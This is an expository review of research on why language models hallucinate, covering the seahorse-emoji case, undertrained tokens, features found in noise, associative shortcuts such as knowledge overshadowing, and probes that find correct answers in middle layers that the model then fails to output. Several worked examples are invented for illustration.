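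In October 2025, the independent researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to examine a model's internal activity as it tried to write the seahorse emoji. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarizes her analysis in detail. In the late layers, the internal vector combined the meanings of "seahorse" and "emoji", much as it would for an emoji that exists. The unembedding then mapped this vector to the best available token, which was some other emoji. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a similar explanation from Brian Huang, who compares the combination to the word arithmetic behind "king" and "queen".

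An invented example with three coordinates, for sea, horse and emoji, shows how the substitution works. Let the internal vector be (2, 2, 3).

| Output | Vector | Logit | Probability | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5 | 42% | 10% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 5 | 42% | 10% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 16% | 4% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) | 7 | – | 76% |

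Softmax compares only the outputs that exist. If the best one is missing, the others share its probability, even if none of them is a good match. In the example, the highest probability drops from 76% to 42%, which contradicts Spicker's claim that the model gives the substitute with the same confidence as a real match. A real model might show a similar drop, but the text a user sees doesn't include the probabilities.

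After the model outputs the wrong emoji, the program runs it again with that emoji in the prompt. The model can now recognise that the emoji is a fish, so it may apologise and try again. But each new attempt ends with the same unembedding, which has no output for the intended emoji. This would explain the long runs of wrong emoji.

Models can't produce a seahorse emoji because no sequence of tokens spells one. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, doesn't include it. It is slightly misleading to blame the lack of a single token, since most real emoji have no token of their own either, and models write them in pieces. *When Smiley Turns Hostile* (2025) reports a test of 1,393 emoji in which the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B split over 97% into several tokens.

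Writing emoji in pieces also complicates Huang's explanation. Computers store the emoji for a horse's face, a tropical fish, a dolphin and a spiral shell as four bytes each, and the first three are the same for all of them. A model that writes emoji byte by byte therefore doesn't specify the animal until the last byte. But the token for that byte also occurs in many unrelated characters, so its vector in the unembedding can't mean only "fish emoji", and earlier layers must help determine that the output is a fish. The logit lens also requires a model's weights, which are public for Llama 3 but not for GPT-5 or Claude, so for those two the explanation is an inference from similar behaviour.

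Spicker distinguishes the seahorse from ordinary hallucination. In his view, the model's knowledge of the world is correct and it only lacks a way to express it. But this doesn't account for the claim that the emoji exists. A model can answer "yes" or "no" without writing any emoji, so the missing output can't explain why it answers "yes". duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two suggestions from Vogel. The models may have learned the mistake from people who believe in the emoji, or they may have generalised from the many other sea creatures in Unicode, as people seem to have done. (Someone did formally propose a seahorse, but the proposal failed in 2018.)

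So the models probably make two separate errors. They first state something false, then output a different emoji from the one they are trying to produce. Only the second error depends on the unembedding. In the first, the model's generalisation matches what people expect, but that expectation is wrong.

An undertrained token is in the model's vocabulary, but the model has learned almost nothing about it. Developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that was common in the first may hardly appear in the second. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. In early 2023, users who asked OpenAI's models to repeat it sometimes got an unrelated word such as "distribute".

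The update rule for token vectors suggests why. If a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding stays close to its random starting values, because the network never processes it. Training only subtracts p·h from its unembedding vector, since the addition (1 − p)h applies only when a token is the correct next token. This pushes all such tokens away from the same contexts, so their unembedding vectors end up close together. When a user types one of these tokens, the network receives an input embedding that its later layers never learned to handle.

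### Input without meaning

Researchers can also remove all meaning from the input and see which features a trained network still activates. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) did this with pure noise, then with scrambled images and text. They then looked for a link between feature activations and false summaries.

The researchers gave 1.3 million images of random pixels to a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, and recorded the internal vectors at each layer. They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer's vectors, so the autoencoders learned their features from noise alone. To find out what each feature stood for, they ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through CLIP and picked the 16 that activated the feature most strongly. They counted a feature as interpretable if the labels of its 16 photographs had an average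 cosine similarity above 0.75.

Many of the features passed, each with a recognisable kind of object or scene. In a stricter test, the researchers added a feature's direction to the residual stream while CLIP processed 32 unrelated photographs. The feature passed only if CLIP's label for all 32 changed to the one associated with the feature. Some features passed, mostly in the early and middle layers, so these directions can affect what the network computes.

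*Inceptionism* had described making pictures of bananas from noise by changing the noise until the network recognised a banana. Suresh and colleagues left the noise unchanged, and they conclude that the network imposes familiar structure on input that has none. Another possible explanation is that CLIP places similar images close together, so even a direction chosen at random might have similar photographs at its far end. The main text doesn't compare the features with random directions. The features also depended heavily on the details of training. Two sets of autoencoders trained on noise, with different random starting points and settings, shared 35% of their features in the first three layers and only 14% in layers 5 and 6.

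For the second experiment, the researchers trained new autoencoders on ordinary images and text. They cut photographs into square tiles, shuffled the tiles, and compared how many features were active in the shuffled and intact versions. They made the same comparison for text in Pythia, a small language model with 160 million parameters.

Shuffling the input increased the number of active features in both CLIP and Pythia. Shuffling the smallest image tiles, 28 pixels wide, added an average of 38 features at layer 6 of CLIP, and shuffling single words added 81 at layer 9 of Pythia. Larger tiles and longer runs of words, which preserve more of the original structure, had less effect. Suresh and colleagues interpret the increase as a wider search for meaning, though they had thought one might expect fewer features in scrambled input.

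The increase may come partly from the autoencoders, which had learned from ordinary input and may need more features to approximate a vector from scrambled input. Some of the extra features may also respond to artificial edges in the images. This version of CLIP reads an image in squares 32 pixels wide, and the 28-pixel tiles don't line up with them, so many squares contain these edges.

The third experiment most closely resembles the hallucination that users encounter. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model, built to judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, scored each summary from 0 (no hallucination) to 1. For every article, the researchers also recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 features while Gemma processed the prompt, before it began writing the summary.

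They used these activations to predict the scores with partial least squares, a method that reduces many measurements to a few weighted sums that vary with the quantity being predicted. At layer 11, the predictions accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores on unseen articles (R² = 0.271). Predictions of whether a summary would score above or below the median were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At layer 18, the features did not predict the scores better than chance.

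So the model's response to an article contains some information about how faithful its summary will be. But some articles are harder to summarise than others. A feature that responds to long legal documents, for example, could predict poor summaries without causing them, and without any search for meaning inside the model.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the ten features that contributed most to the prediction at layer 11 and set them to zero while Gemma read the prompt. In the worst quarter of the summaries, 252 in all, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

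The fall is evidence that at least some of those ten features contribute to unfaithful summaries, but the size of their effect is unclear. A group chosen for its extreme scores tends to look less extreme on a second measurement, so almost any disturbance of the model might have lowered the average. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that suppressing ten random features in the same articles lowers the scores less, and the paper's main text doesn't report such a comparison. The summaries were also still mostly unfaithful afterwards, at least by the scores of the model used to evaluate them.

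Suresh and colleagues propose that unclear input activates more features, and that these lead to hallucinated output, but their experiments leave a gap between the two claims. They found features in noise only in CLIP, which doesn't write text, and they predicted hallucinations only in Gemma, using unscrambled articles. They didn't show that the articles with the worst summaries activated more features than the others, or that the ten suppressed features resembled those that appear in response to noise.

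The models were also small. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and a larger model might summarise most of the same articles without trouble.

### Does interpolation carry over to language models?

The strongest result in these studies, that stray samples disappear under the true score, comes from a diffusion model. A language model also computes with smooth functions, and an unfamiliar prompt could well produce an internal vector between two familiar ones. But its final step selects a whole token, whereas a diffusion model outputs numbers, and a number between two valid ones may be invalid.

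In the earlier two-city example, the internal vector (2, 1) favoured Paris and (2, −1) favoured Lyon. Halfway between them, at (2, 0), both cities have a logit of 2 and a probability of just under 50%. The program then picks one. It can't write a blend of the two, whereas a diffusion model can draw something between two shapes.

Blends could still form over several tokens. Suppose the training data mentions two chemists with similar names, one born in Lyon in 1931 and the other in Lille in 1958. A model whose internal vector lies between the two might write "Lyon" and then "1958". Each token would be correct for one of the chemists, but the sentence would be true of neither, rather like the image with two squares. The model could avoid this, because "Lyon" is already part of its input when it predicts the year. A model with no information about either chemist could also produce the same sentence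 by guessing twice. To distinguish blending from guessing, researchers could train a small model on an invented language with known facts and check whether its predictions for in-between names are mixtures of the predictions for their neighbours.

"Hallucination" also means different things for diffusion models and language models. Aithal and colleagues count a sample as a hallucination if it has practically no chance of occurring in the real data. A hand with eight fingers meets that definition in their set of photographs. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" doesn't, because people make that mistake and publish it. A true sentence about a newly discovered beetle, however, may be unlike anything in the training text. A diffusion model that learned the distribution of their photographs perfectly would stop drawing extra fingers, but a language model that learned the distribution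 of human writing perfectly would still sometimes name Sydney as Australia's capital.

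## Why does a model give a wrong answer that is close in meaning to the right one?

In one test, researchers gave a language model the prompt "I am in a forest. I see a trunk. Is it an automobile part?" and it answered yes. The training data must have contained plenty of text about forests and tree trunks, so a lack of data doesn't explain the mistake. The word "forest" should have made it clear that the trunk was a tree's, but "trunk" and "automobile" also occur together very often, and the model seems to have followed that association. Its answer uses a real meaning of "trunk" that doesn't fit the context.

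Several research groups have proposed that many hallucinations arise when a strong association outweighs the cue that should decide the answer. Different groups have looked for the association in the model's internal vectors, the wording of the prompt, the balance of the training data, and the facts a model can state when asked for them separately.

### Following a meaning through the layers

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Aberdeen first posted Distributional Semantics Tracing, a method for analyzing a model's internal vectors. At each layer, it applies the logit lens at the position where the answer is due and keeps only the top few concepts. To estimate how strongly each concept supports the others, it then corrupts tokens in the prompt and measures how the concepts' scores change.

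In some sentences, the word "river" shows that "bank" means the edge of the water. When a model misreads such a sentence, its earlier layers contain river concepts, such as water and shore, and its later layers contain finance concepts, such as money and loan. If corrupting "river" lowers the score of "shore" but hardly affects "loan", the finance concepts depend little on "river" and probably depend on "bank" and on each other. This shift from river concepts to finance concepts is called drift. It leaves the residual stream representing concepts that often occur together in training text but don't fit the prompt.

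The researchers tested the method on Racing Thoughts, a set of questions designed to reveal this kind of misreading, using four models of 135 million to about one billion parameters. They scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, meaning how well it matched what the model had done. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a form of causal tracing and 0.49 for the logit lens alone. They also derived a Contextual Alignment Score, which measures how well the internal concepts fit the prompt, and reported that it strongly predicts which prompts a model will get wrong.

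The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows the true cause of each answer. In the current version of the work, a language model acts as the judge. It reads the prompt, the answer and the explanation but doesn't see the internal vectors, so it can only assess whether the explanation is plausible. In one published example, the prompt stated that Chad had just renamed its capital Canberra and asked whether the capital was now called Canberra. The model answered no, and the explanation cited real-world geography. The judge gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 for disregarding the prompt, even though real-world geography may well be the reason for the model's answer.

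The method also uses the known right answers to choose which concepts to follow. This is reasonable for explaining an error after the fact, but it makes the alignment score less impressive as a predictor, since a system that warned users of errors would not have those answers.

An earlier version of the paper made the bolder claims that a model has a "commitment layer", after which it can no longer recover from an error, and that a fast associative pathway conflicts with a slow contextual one. The researchers acknowledged in that version that they had not isolated the two pathways causally. The abstract of the current version mentions neither claim and proposes only that the representation drifts.

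Even the evidence for drift calls for some caution, because the logit lens can be unreliable in the middle layers. The alignment score partly addresses this problem by separating wrong answers from right ones, but it shows only that drift accompanies errors. To test whether drift causes them, researchers could copy the vector from a layer where "river" still dominates into a later layer and see whether the right meaning returns.

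### Words that trigger an answer

Researchers can also look for the association in a model's outputs, without examining its internals. When asked to continue a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name starts with "El", Olmo-7B named singers who were not born there, such as Elton John. A correct answer would have been Elvis Crespo. Elton John became more likely when the text also said that the singer never watched *The Lion King*. That sentence gives no reason to choose him, but he composed songs for the film, and its title was enough to raise his probability.

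Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, explain such errors by subsequences, which are sets of tokens that occur in a prompt in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. They define the association between a subsequence s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o in the output, given s in the input) / P(o in the output)]

If *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" five times as likely as usual, Ψ is log 5. If the subsequences act independently, their associations add up. Because the associations are logarithms, adding them multiplies the probability by each factor in turn. The example below uses invented factors.

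| | Elton John | Elvis Crespo |
|---|---|---|
| Usual probability | 1% | 1% |
| "successful singer" | ×4 | ×2 |
| "born in New York" | ×1 | ×6 |
| Probability so far | 4% | 12% |
| "Lion King" | ×5 | ×1 |
| Final probability | 20% | 12% |

The birthplace still counts as much as before, but a stronger association outweighs it. Sun and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which no subsequence is strongly associated with any answer, as with very rare facts. In those cases, the model's answer is more or less a guess, and the error depends on chance in the sampling.

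The independence assumption is not realistic. "New", "York" and "New York" are all subsequences of the same prompt and nearly always occur together, so the formula counts the same evidence several times. With enough cues, it can give a probability above 100%. Sun and colleagues argue that transformers make the assumption reasonable, because a transformer can give each subsequence its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The logit of the next token is then a weighted sum of contributions from all the subsequences present. But their theorem is about what a transformer can represent, and doesn't show that training produces this arrangement or that the phrases occur independently in real text.

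In a simplified version of training, the correction to each association is limited by the product of how often the subsequence occurs and how far off the model's prediction is. An association with a rare subsequence therefore gets little correction even if the prediction is badly wrong. The update rule for token vectors also favours common contexts.

To find the subsequence behind a particular error, the researchers generate 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar embeddings, such as "Robert" for "Raymond". They record how often the same error appears when a given token is kept. Then they build longer subsequences one token at a time, keeping the twenty best candidates at each step.

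They tested the results by keeping the chosen subsequence, half the length of the original prompt, and filling in the rest with random tokens or text from other language models. The original error recurred in 46.5% of these new prompts for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 42.5% for Olmo-7B. With the best standard method for finding influential tokens, it recurred in 19.8% and 27.5%, respectively. In one example, the original prompt asked GPT-4o to summarise a paper but gave only its web address, and the model described a different, much more famous paper on an optimisation method called Adam. It still named the Adam paper when a sentence about a cat in an enchanted garden replaced the request and only a similar address remained.

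The comparison favours the new method because it searches for subsequences that reproduce the error and is then scored on whether they do. The standard methods were built to explain a single prompt. The results also vary widely. For the Llama model, the rate was 29% on biographies and 86.8% on one set of numerical questions.

A deeper difficulty is that the theory defines associations by what the model outputs, so some combination of associations will fit almost any error. Sun and colleagues apply it to some fifteen previously proposed causes, including the reversal curse. The theory becomes more informative when they compare it with something outside the model. Olmo's training data is public, so they counted how often documents containing the trigger also contained the hallucinated answer. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. The association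 therefore seems to come largely from the training text, though this comparison covers only one model and a correlation can't rule out other influences.

### How a common fact hides a rarer one

Researchers can test the influence of training data more directly by writing the data themselves. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the name "knowledge overshadowing" to cases where one condition in a question makes a model neglect another. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

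A follow-up paper, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained models from scratch on artificial sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. The sentences came in paired groups, one common and one rare, that shared most of their tokens. In the common group, the shared tokens and a distinguishing token *a* led to answer A. In the rare group, the same shared tokens and a different token *b* led to answer B. The training sentences were all true in the sense that each had a fixed right answer, so false training data couldn't explain any errors.

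They measured the relative hallucination rate R, which is how often the model answers A to the rare prompt, divided by how often it answers A correctly to the common one. If it gives A to 40% of the rare prompts and 80% of the common ones, R is 50%. They then varied three quantities, one at a time:

- P is the number of common sentences divided by the number of rare ones.
- L is the number of shared and distinguishing tokens together, divided by the number of distinguishing tokens.
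- S is the size of the model.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each, which the paper states as three equations:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The constants come from fitting the lines to the results. P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which the lines reach zero.

For "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six are shared, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. If β is 0.2 and L_c is 1 (both invented values), with logarithms to base 10, the predicted R is 0.2 × log 7, or about 17%. Replacing "singer" with "singer and recording artist" gives four distinguishing words, so L falls to 10/4 = 2.5 and R to about 8%. Stating the deciding condition at greater length should therefore reduce the error. The law can hold only within a limited range, because the predicted R eventually drops below zero at one end and rises without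 limit at the other.

Zhang and colleagues next fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language and used the lines from the artificial data to predict the error rates. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 46% when the true rate was 50%. They also give a suggestive example from GPT-4o. Asked how likely a dead cat was to be alive when someone opened Schrödinger's box, it answered 0%. When the prompt described the famous thought experiment at more length, but with the cat still dead from the start, it answered 50%.

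The training experiments are the best evidence in this group that an imbalance in the data causes errors, because the researchers set the imbalance themselves. They also show that the effect doesn't depend on meaning, since the models gave the common answer to the rare prompt even though the artificial sentences had no meaning. In ordinary language, prompts that share many words tend to be about the same subject, so an error caused by shared words will often look like a confusion of meaning.

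The claim about model size is less secure. The models had up to 13 billion parameters, but the researchers trained them from scratch on fewer than 20 million tokens. Olmo-7B, by comparison, was trained on a collection of about three trillion. A large model trained on so little data may simply memorise the common sentences faster than a small one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports a related effect in Qwen and Llama models. In the larger models, a larger share of hallucinations occurs while the correct answer already has substantial probability. The number of such errors may not rise, though, because larger models may hallucinate less overall.

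Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing how models choose their output could recover the neglected condition. Their method removes a word from the prompt, compares the probabilities with and without it, and favours answers that the word made more likely. They illustrate it with a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning, for which a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. If Bengio had a probability of 40% with "African" in the prompt and 50% without it, and a Kenyan researcher had 10% with it and 1% without it, the ratios would be 0.8 and 10. The method would therefore choose the Kenyan.

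This raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about passages with swapped names. On proverbs that the prompt required to end in an unusual word, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. The overshadowed word must therefore have had some effect on the probabilities, even where it hadn't changed the answer. But most answers were still wrong, so overshadowing may be only part of the cause, or the correction may be too crude.

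### When the model can state the facts

If an association outweighs the cue that determines the right answer, a model should sometimes fail on a question even though it can state every fact needed to answer it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They call the failure inference misalignment, a mismatch between the answer the prompt supports and the one that common training patterns favour.

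One formal model describes inference in two stages. The language model first picks out a key, the feature of the prompt that seems most informative, and the key then brings up a task, such as a relation to recall or a decision to make. For example, when someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many language models recommend walking. They treat the distance as the key, although the car has to be there. A language model can also find the right key but bring up the wrong relation. If a prompt describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, the model may still answer Einstein, because relativity and Einstein are closely linked in text.

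The main theorem concerns a prompt with two candidate answers, each reached through its own pair of key and task. Let π be how often a pair occurs in the training data. In simplified form, the theorem says that

P(shortcut answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(shortcut pair) / π(right pair)

If the shortcut pair is 50 times as common, the wrong answer is at least roughly 50 times as likely. By a second theorem, if the model prefers the shortcut answer while an ideal predictor prefers the right one, the model's probabilities must differ from the ideal predictor's by at least a certain amount.

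The first theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two keys or of the tasks, so the frequencies decide the answer almost by definition. Hu and colleagues also prove a weaker version, in which the prompt can shift the balance by a limited amount. If the prompt can favour the right answer by at most a factor of ten, a shortcut that is 50 times as common still wins by at least five to one, but one that is only five times as common can lose. This version is more believable, but its predictions depend on the size of that limit, which nobody has measured.

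The researchers paired scientists with similar biographies and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. In each of 2,925 questions, models had to choose between the two names without using the web. The researchers also asked separate questions about the deciding fact for each scientist. The last column of the table gives the error rate when the model had answered both of these fact questions correctly.

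| Model | Thinking | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles in the prompt | Errors when both facts were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% |
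| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% |

Ignorance accounts for some of the errors. With high thinking, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 37.2% of the questions for which it had missed at least one fact, and on only 6.3% of those for which it had stated both facts correctly. But the second group accounted for 53% of its errors. Some of those correct statements may have been lucky guesses, though probably not enough to explain such a large share.

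Almost all the errors disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so the questions are mostly sound and the models can compare two people when given the relevant facts. The reversal curse similarly depends on whether a fact is in the weights or in the prompt. Thinking before answering may help Claude and DeepSeek for the same reason, because a fact the model has written down becomes part of its input. Thinking made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with more of it. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it wrote the questions.

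In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous than the right one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong on 8.2% of those questions, compared with 13.5% of the rest. This contradicts a simple reading of the theory, in which frequency in the training data decides the answer. Models may rule out famous people more easily because they have learned more about them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful shortcuts are specific associations, such as between a person and a university, rather than fame in general. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training data and couldn't count these associations, which makes their explanation difficult to refute.

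The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash, starting from a database of words that people associate with each other. In one, a mechanic needs to read the serial number on a mower and try a new key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to bring the mower. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without thinking. The prompts contained the condition that decides the answer, so a missing fact about a person can't explain these errors.

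Shortcuts like these may develop gradually during training. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* models knowledge as a graph, with entities as points and learned transitions as the links between them. Early in training, memorised links override the restrictions in the prompt. Later, multi-step routes that the model often follows collapse into a direct link, which skips the steps where a restriction might have applied.

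### Telling the accounts apart

All four accounts predict that the model will answer yes to the question about the trunk in the forest, so that answer alone doesn't support one account over the others. They differ on what should happen when researchers change the question or look inside the model.

If Sun and colleagues are right, the words "trunk" and "automobile part" should produce a yes even when random words replace the rest of the prompt. Knowledge overshadowing predicts more errors as the text around "forest" grows longer, as long as the added text doesn't help identify the trunk. Inference misalignment predicts that the same model, when asked separately, will answer that a trunk in a forest is part of a tree. Only Distributional Semantics Tracing makes a prediction about the layers, which is that tree concepts should be stronger than car concepts at some layer and weaker at a later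 one. If car concepts were stronger from the start, there would be no drift, but the other three accounts could still be right.

The accounts can also apply to different errors. A model that has seen a fact once in trillions of tokens may get it wrong for purely statistical reasons, without a strong rival association. A common word may also have an advantage in the final readout regardless of the prompt. The fame result suggests that such general advantages don't explain the confusion between scientists, but they could contribute to other errors.

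The four accounts have not been tested equally by intervention. Zhang and colleagues changed the training data and saw the error rate change, which is strong evidence of causation, at least for small artificial datasets. They also intervened on the output probabilities. Sun and colleagues and Hu and colleagues intervened only on the prompt. Distributional Semantics Tracing also corrupts prompt tokens, but it uses the results to draw its map of concepts, not to test whether drift produces the error.

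*Hidden Commitment* reports an intervention on the internal vectors of a small Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. When two documents in the prompt contradicted each other, the model often answered from one of them without mentioning the conflict. A direction in its residual stream indicated which document it would follow, and pushing the vector along that direction changed the choice. But both answers were in the prompt, so this doesn't test whether an association from training can outweigh information in the prompt. A similar experiment on the forest question would require finding a direction that separates the two kinds of trunk, pushing the vector towards the tree trunk, and checking that the answer changes to "no" while unrelated answers stay the same.

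## Is the right answer missing inside the model, or present but not chosen?

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for a footballer may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it but given another city a higher score. In the first case, the model needs a source to consult, or it should decline to answer. In the second, a different prompt or a small change to the model's internal vectors might be enough to produce the right answer.

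Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases by having models answer each question six times. They counted a fact as known if the model was right all six times and unknown if it was never right, and they left out everything in between. They then repeated the questions about known facts with a different prompt. Some answers became wrong, even with a prompt that told the model to be entirely factual. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

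Across three models and four kinds of prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers about known facts were wrong. The rates were highest when the prompt contained false answers to other questions. Adding an instruction to answer factually despite any errors in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The models had already answered the ones about known facts correctly six times out of six, so almost any change to the one prompt that failed might have helped. But these errors, like the confusions between scientists that Hu and colleagues found, confirm that a wrong answer doesn't always mean the fact is missing from the model.

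### Reading the answer from the middle layers

Simhi and colleagues judged what a model knows by its output. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked inside the model for the right answer as it was about to give a wrong one. They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with one to eight billion parameters, 500 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The questions are hard for models of this size, which answered only 14% to 28% correctly.

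The researchers looked only at the first token of each answer. They counted a question as a failure if some other token containing a letter or digit had a higher logit than the right token at the end of the prompt. For each failure, they applied the logit lens to the middle layers, from 40% to 90% of the way through the network, and recorded the right token's best score. They did the same for up to eight decoys, the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces for a birthplace question. If the right token beat every decoy, they called the answer readable.

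With the logit lens, the answer was readable in 23.2% to 41.8% of failures, depending on the model. Because the logit lens can give misleading results in the middle layers, the researchers also trained two other methods. The answer was readable in 33.3% to 42.5% of failures with a version of the lens that has a learned correction for each layer, and in 27.2% to 30.8% with a probe trained to tell right answers from decoys. Picking at random from nine candidates would succeed 11% of the time, and a control probe, trained with a random candidate labelled as the right one, scored close to that, at 10.0% to 14.9%. The three methods often gave different results on individual questions, and the answer was readable with all three in only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures.

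A probe may pick the right answer using a model's internal vector even if the vector doesn't encode that answer. If the vector indicated only that a person was French, the probe could choose Paris over Boston, Osaka and six other foreign cities without any information about where in France the person was born. A probe trained on true answers can also learn that London is a common birthplace, which helps whenever London is the answer. The control probe can't learn this, so comparing the two probes doesn't rule out this explanation.

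### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson describe each failure by its selection margin, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

M = z(answer) − z(strongest rival)

The right token ranks first if the margin M is positive. A negative M can mean that the right token has too little support, that its rival has a lot, or both.

To test how much the answer's support matters, the researchers edited the final internal vector before the unembedding. They moved it along the direction of the right token's vector until its support in that direction reached the median for questions the model had answered correctly. The table shows such an edit for Paris and Lyon, whose token vectors in the earlier example were (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). It assumes that Paris typically has a logit of 3 when the model answers correctly.

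| Vector before | Paris | Lyon | Margin | Vector after | Paris | Lyon | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 | (2.75, 0.25) | 3 | 2.875 | 0.125 |
| (2, −1.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 | (3.25, −0.25) | 3 | 3.125 | −0.125 |

The edit also raises Lyon, because the two cities' vectors point in similar directions. In the second row, Lyon gains enough to stay ahead. Anyone who has the starting vector can calculate this in advance. In the eight models, the calculation predicted that the rival would stay ahead in 7.3% to 16.4% of failures. The edit failed in all of those cases, which follows from the algebra.

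Overall, raising the answer's support put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. A random push of the same size did so in at most 0.6%, and lowering the rival to its typical level did so in 2.6% to 7.6%. In five newer Qwen3 models, raising the answer's support worked in 47.0% of failures for the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 85.4% for the largest, with 14 billion. (An earlier version of the paper reported that the edit almost never worked in one Qwen model. The researchers had normalised the final vector twice by mistake. They have since corrected this and changed the prompts, and the edit now works in 90.7% of that model's failures.)

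These high rates don't show that the models had the answers. The researchers needed the right token to choose the direction of the edit, and a similar push towards a wrong token might well put that token first. The edit also worked on failures in which no answer was readable. The result shows that enough support at the readout changes the choice, which is all Ruscio and Thompson claim. It doesn't explain why the support was low, since a model that had never seen the fact would also give the right token too little support.

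The tokens after the first are better evidence of what the model knows, because the model has to supply them. When the researchers made the edit during generation and let the model continue, only 30.5% to 38.0% of the full answers were right. A first token such as "San" can begin San Diego as easily as San Francisco. Some of the correct answers are also weak evidence of knowledge, since a one-token answer needs no continuation and some longer answers are easy to guess from their first token.

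Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether common words win because they score higher whatever the question. They averaged the final vectors for all 500 questions and computed logits from the average. These logits tended to be higher for common tokens, and were higher for the wrong token than the right one in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Some of this is expected, since the wrong token is in the comparison only because it scored well. Ruscio and Thompson then removed the direction associated with frequency from each final vector. This shifted the models towards rarer words, but the right one usually still lacked the support to come first. It came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

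### Why readable answers were no easier to repair

Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the edit repairs a failure more easily when the right answer is readable, as it should if that answer had nearly been chosen. They paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had about the same margin. Under the logit lens, the readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, though in three of the models the difference could be due to chance.

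The design of the edit suggests a reason. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 and its rival 13 in one failure, and 6 and 9 in another. The right token trails by 3 in both. If the edit raises it to 12 and leaves the rival alone, it still trails by 1 in the first case but leads by 3 in the second. Readable answers tend to start closer to the target, so the edit adds less to them and may not raise them above the rival.

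Ruscio and Thompson don't claim to have shown that stronger rivals are the reason. They could match the margins only approximately, and token vectors differ in length, so equal support doesn't always mean equal logits. In the Qwen3 models, the readable answers started with more support, but the support for their rivals was not measurably higher. The comparison in the eight original models is also provisional, because it matched records by question text and a few questions appear more than once.

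### Changing only the phrasing

If a model gives the right answer to a question in one format and a wrong answer in another, it probably has the fact. Ruscio and Thompson asked each question in four formats, which differed in details such as whether the labels were "Question" and "Answer" or "Q" and "A". Each model answered between 18 and 45 of 500 questions correctly in one format and wrongly in another.

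They then used activation patching on these pairs, copying the residual stream at the last position from the successful run into the failing one three quarters of the way through the layers, and letting the remaining layers run. The right token ranked first in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question did this in at most 12.0% of cases, so a well-formatted prompt alone doesn't explain the effect.

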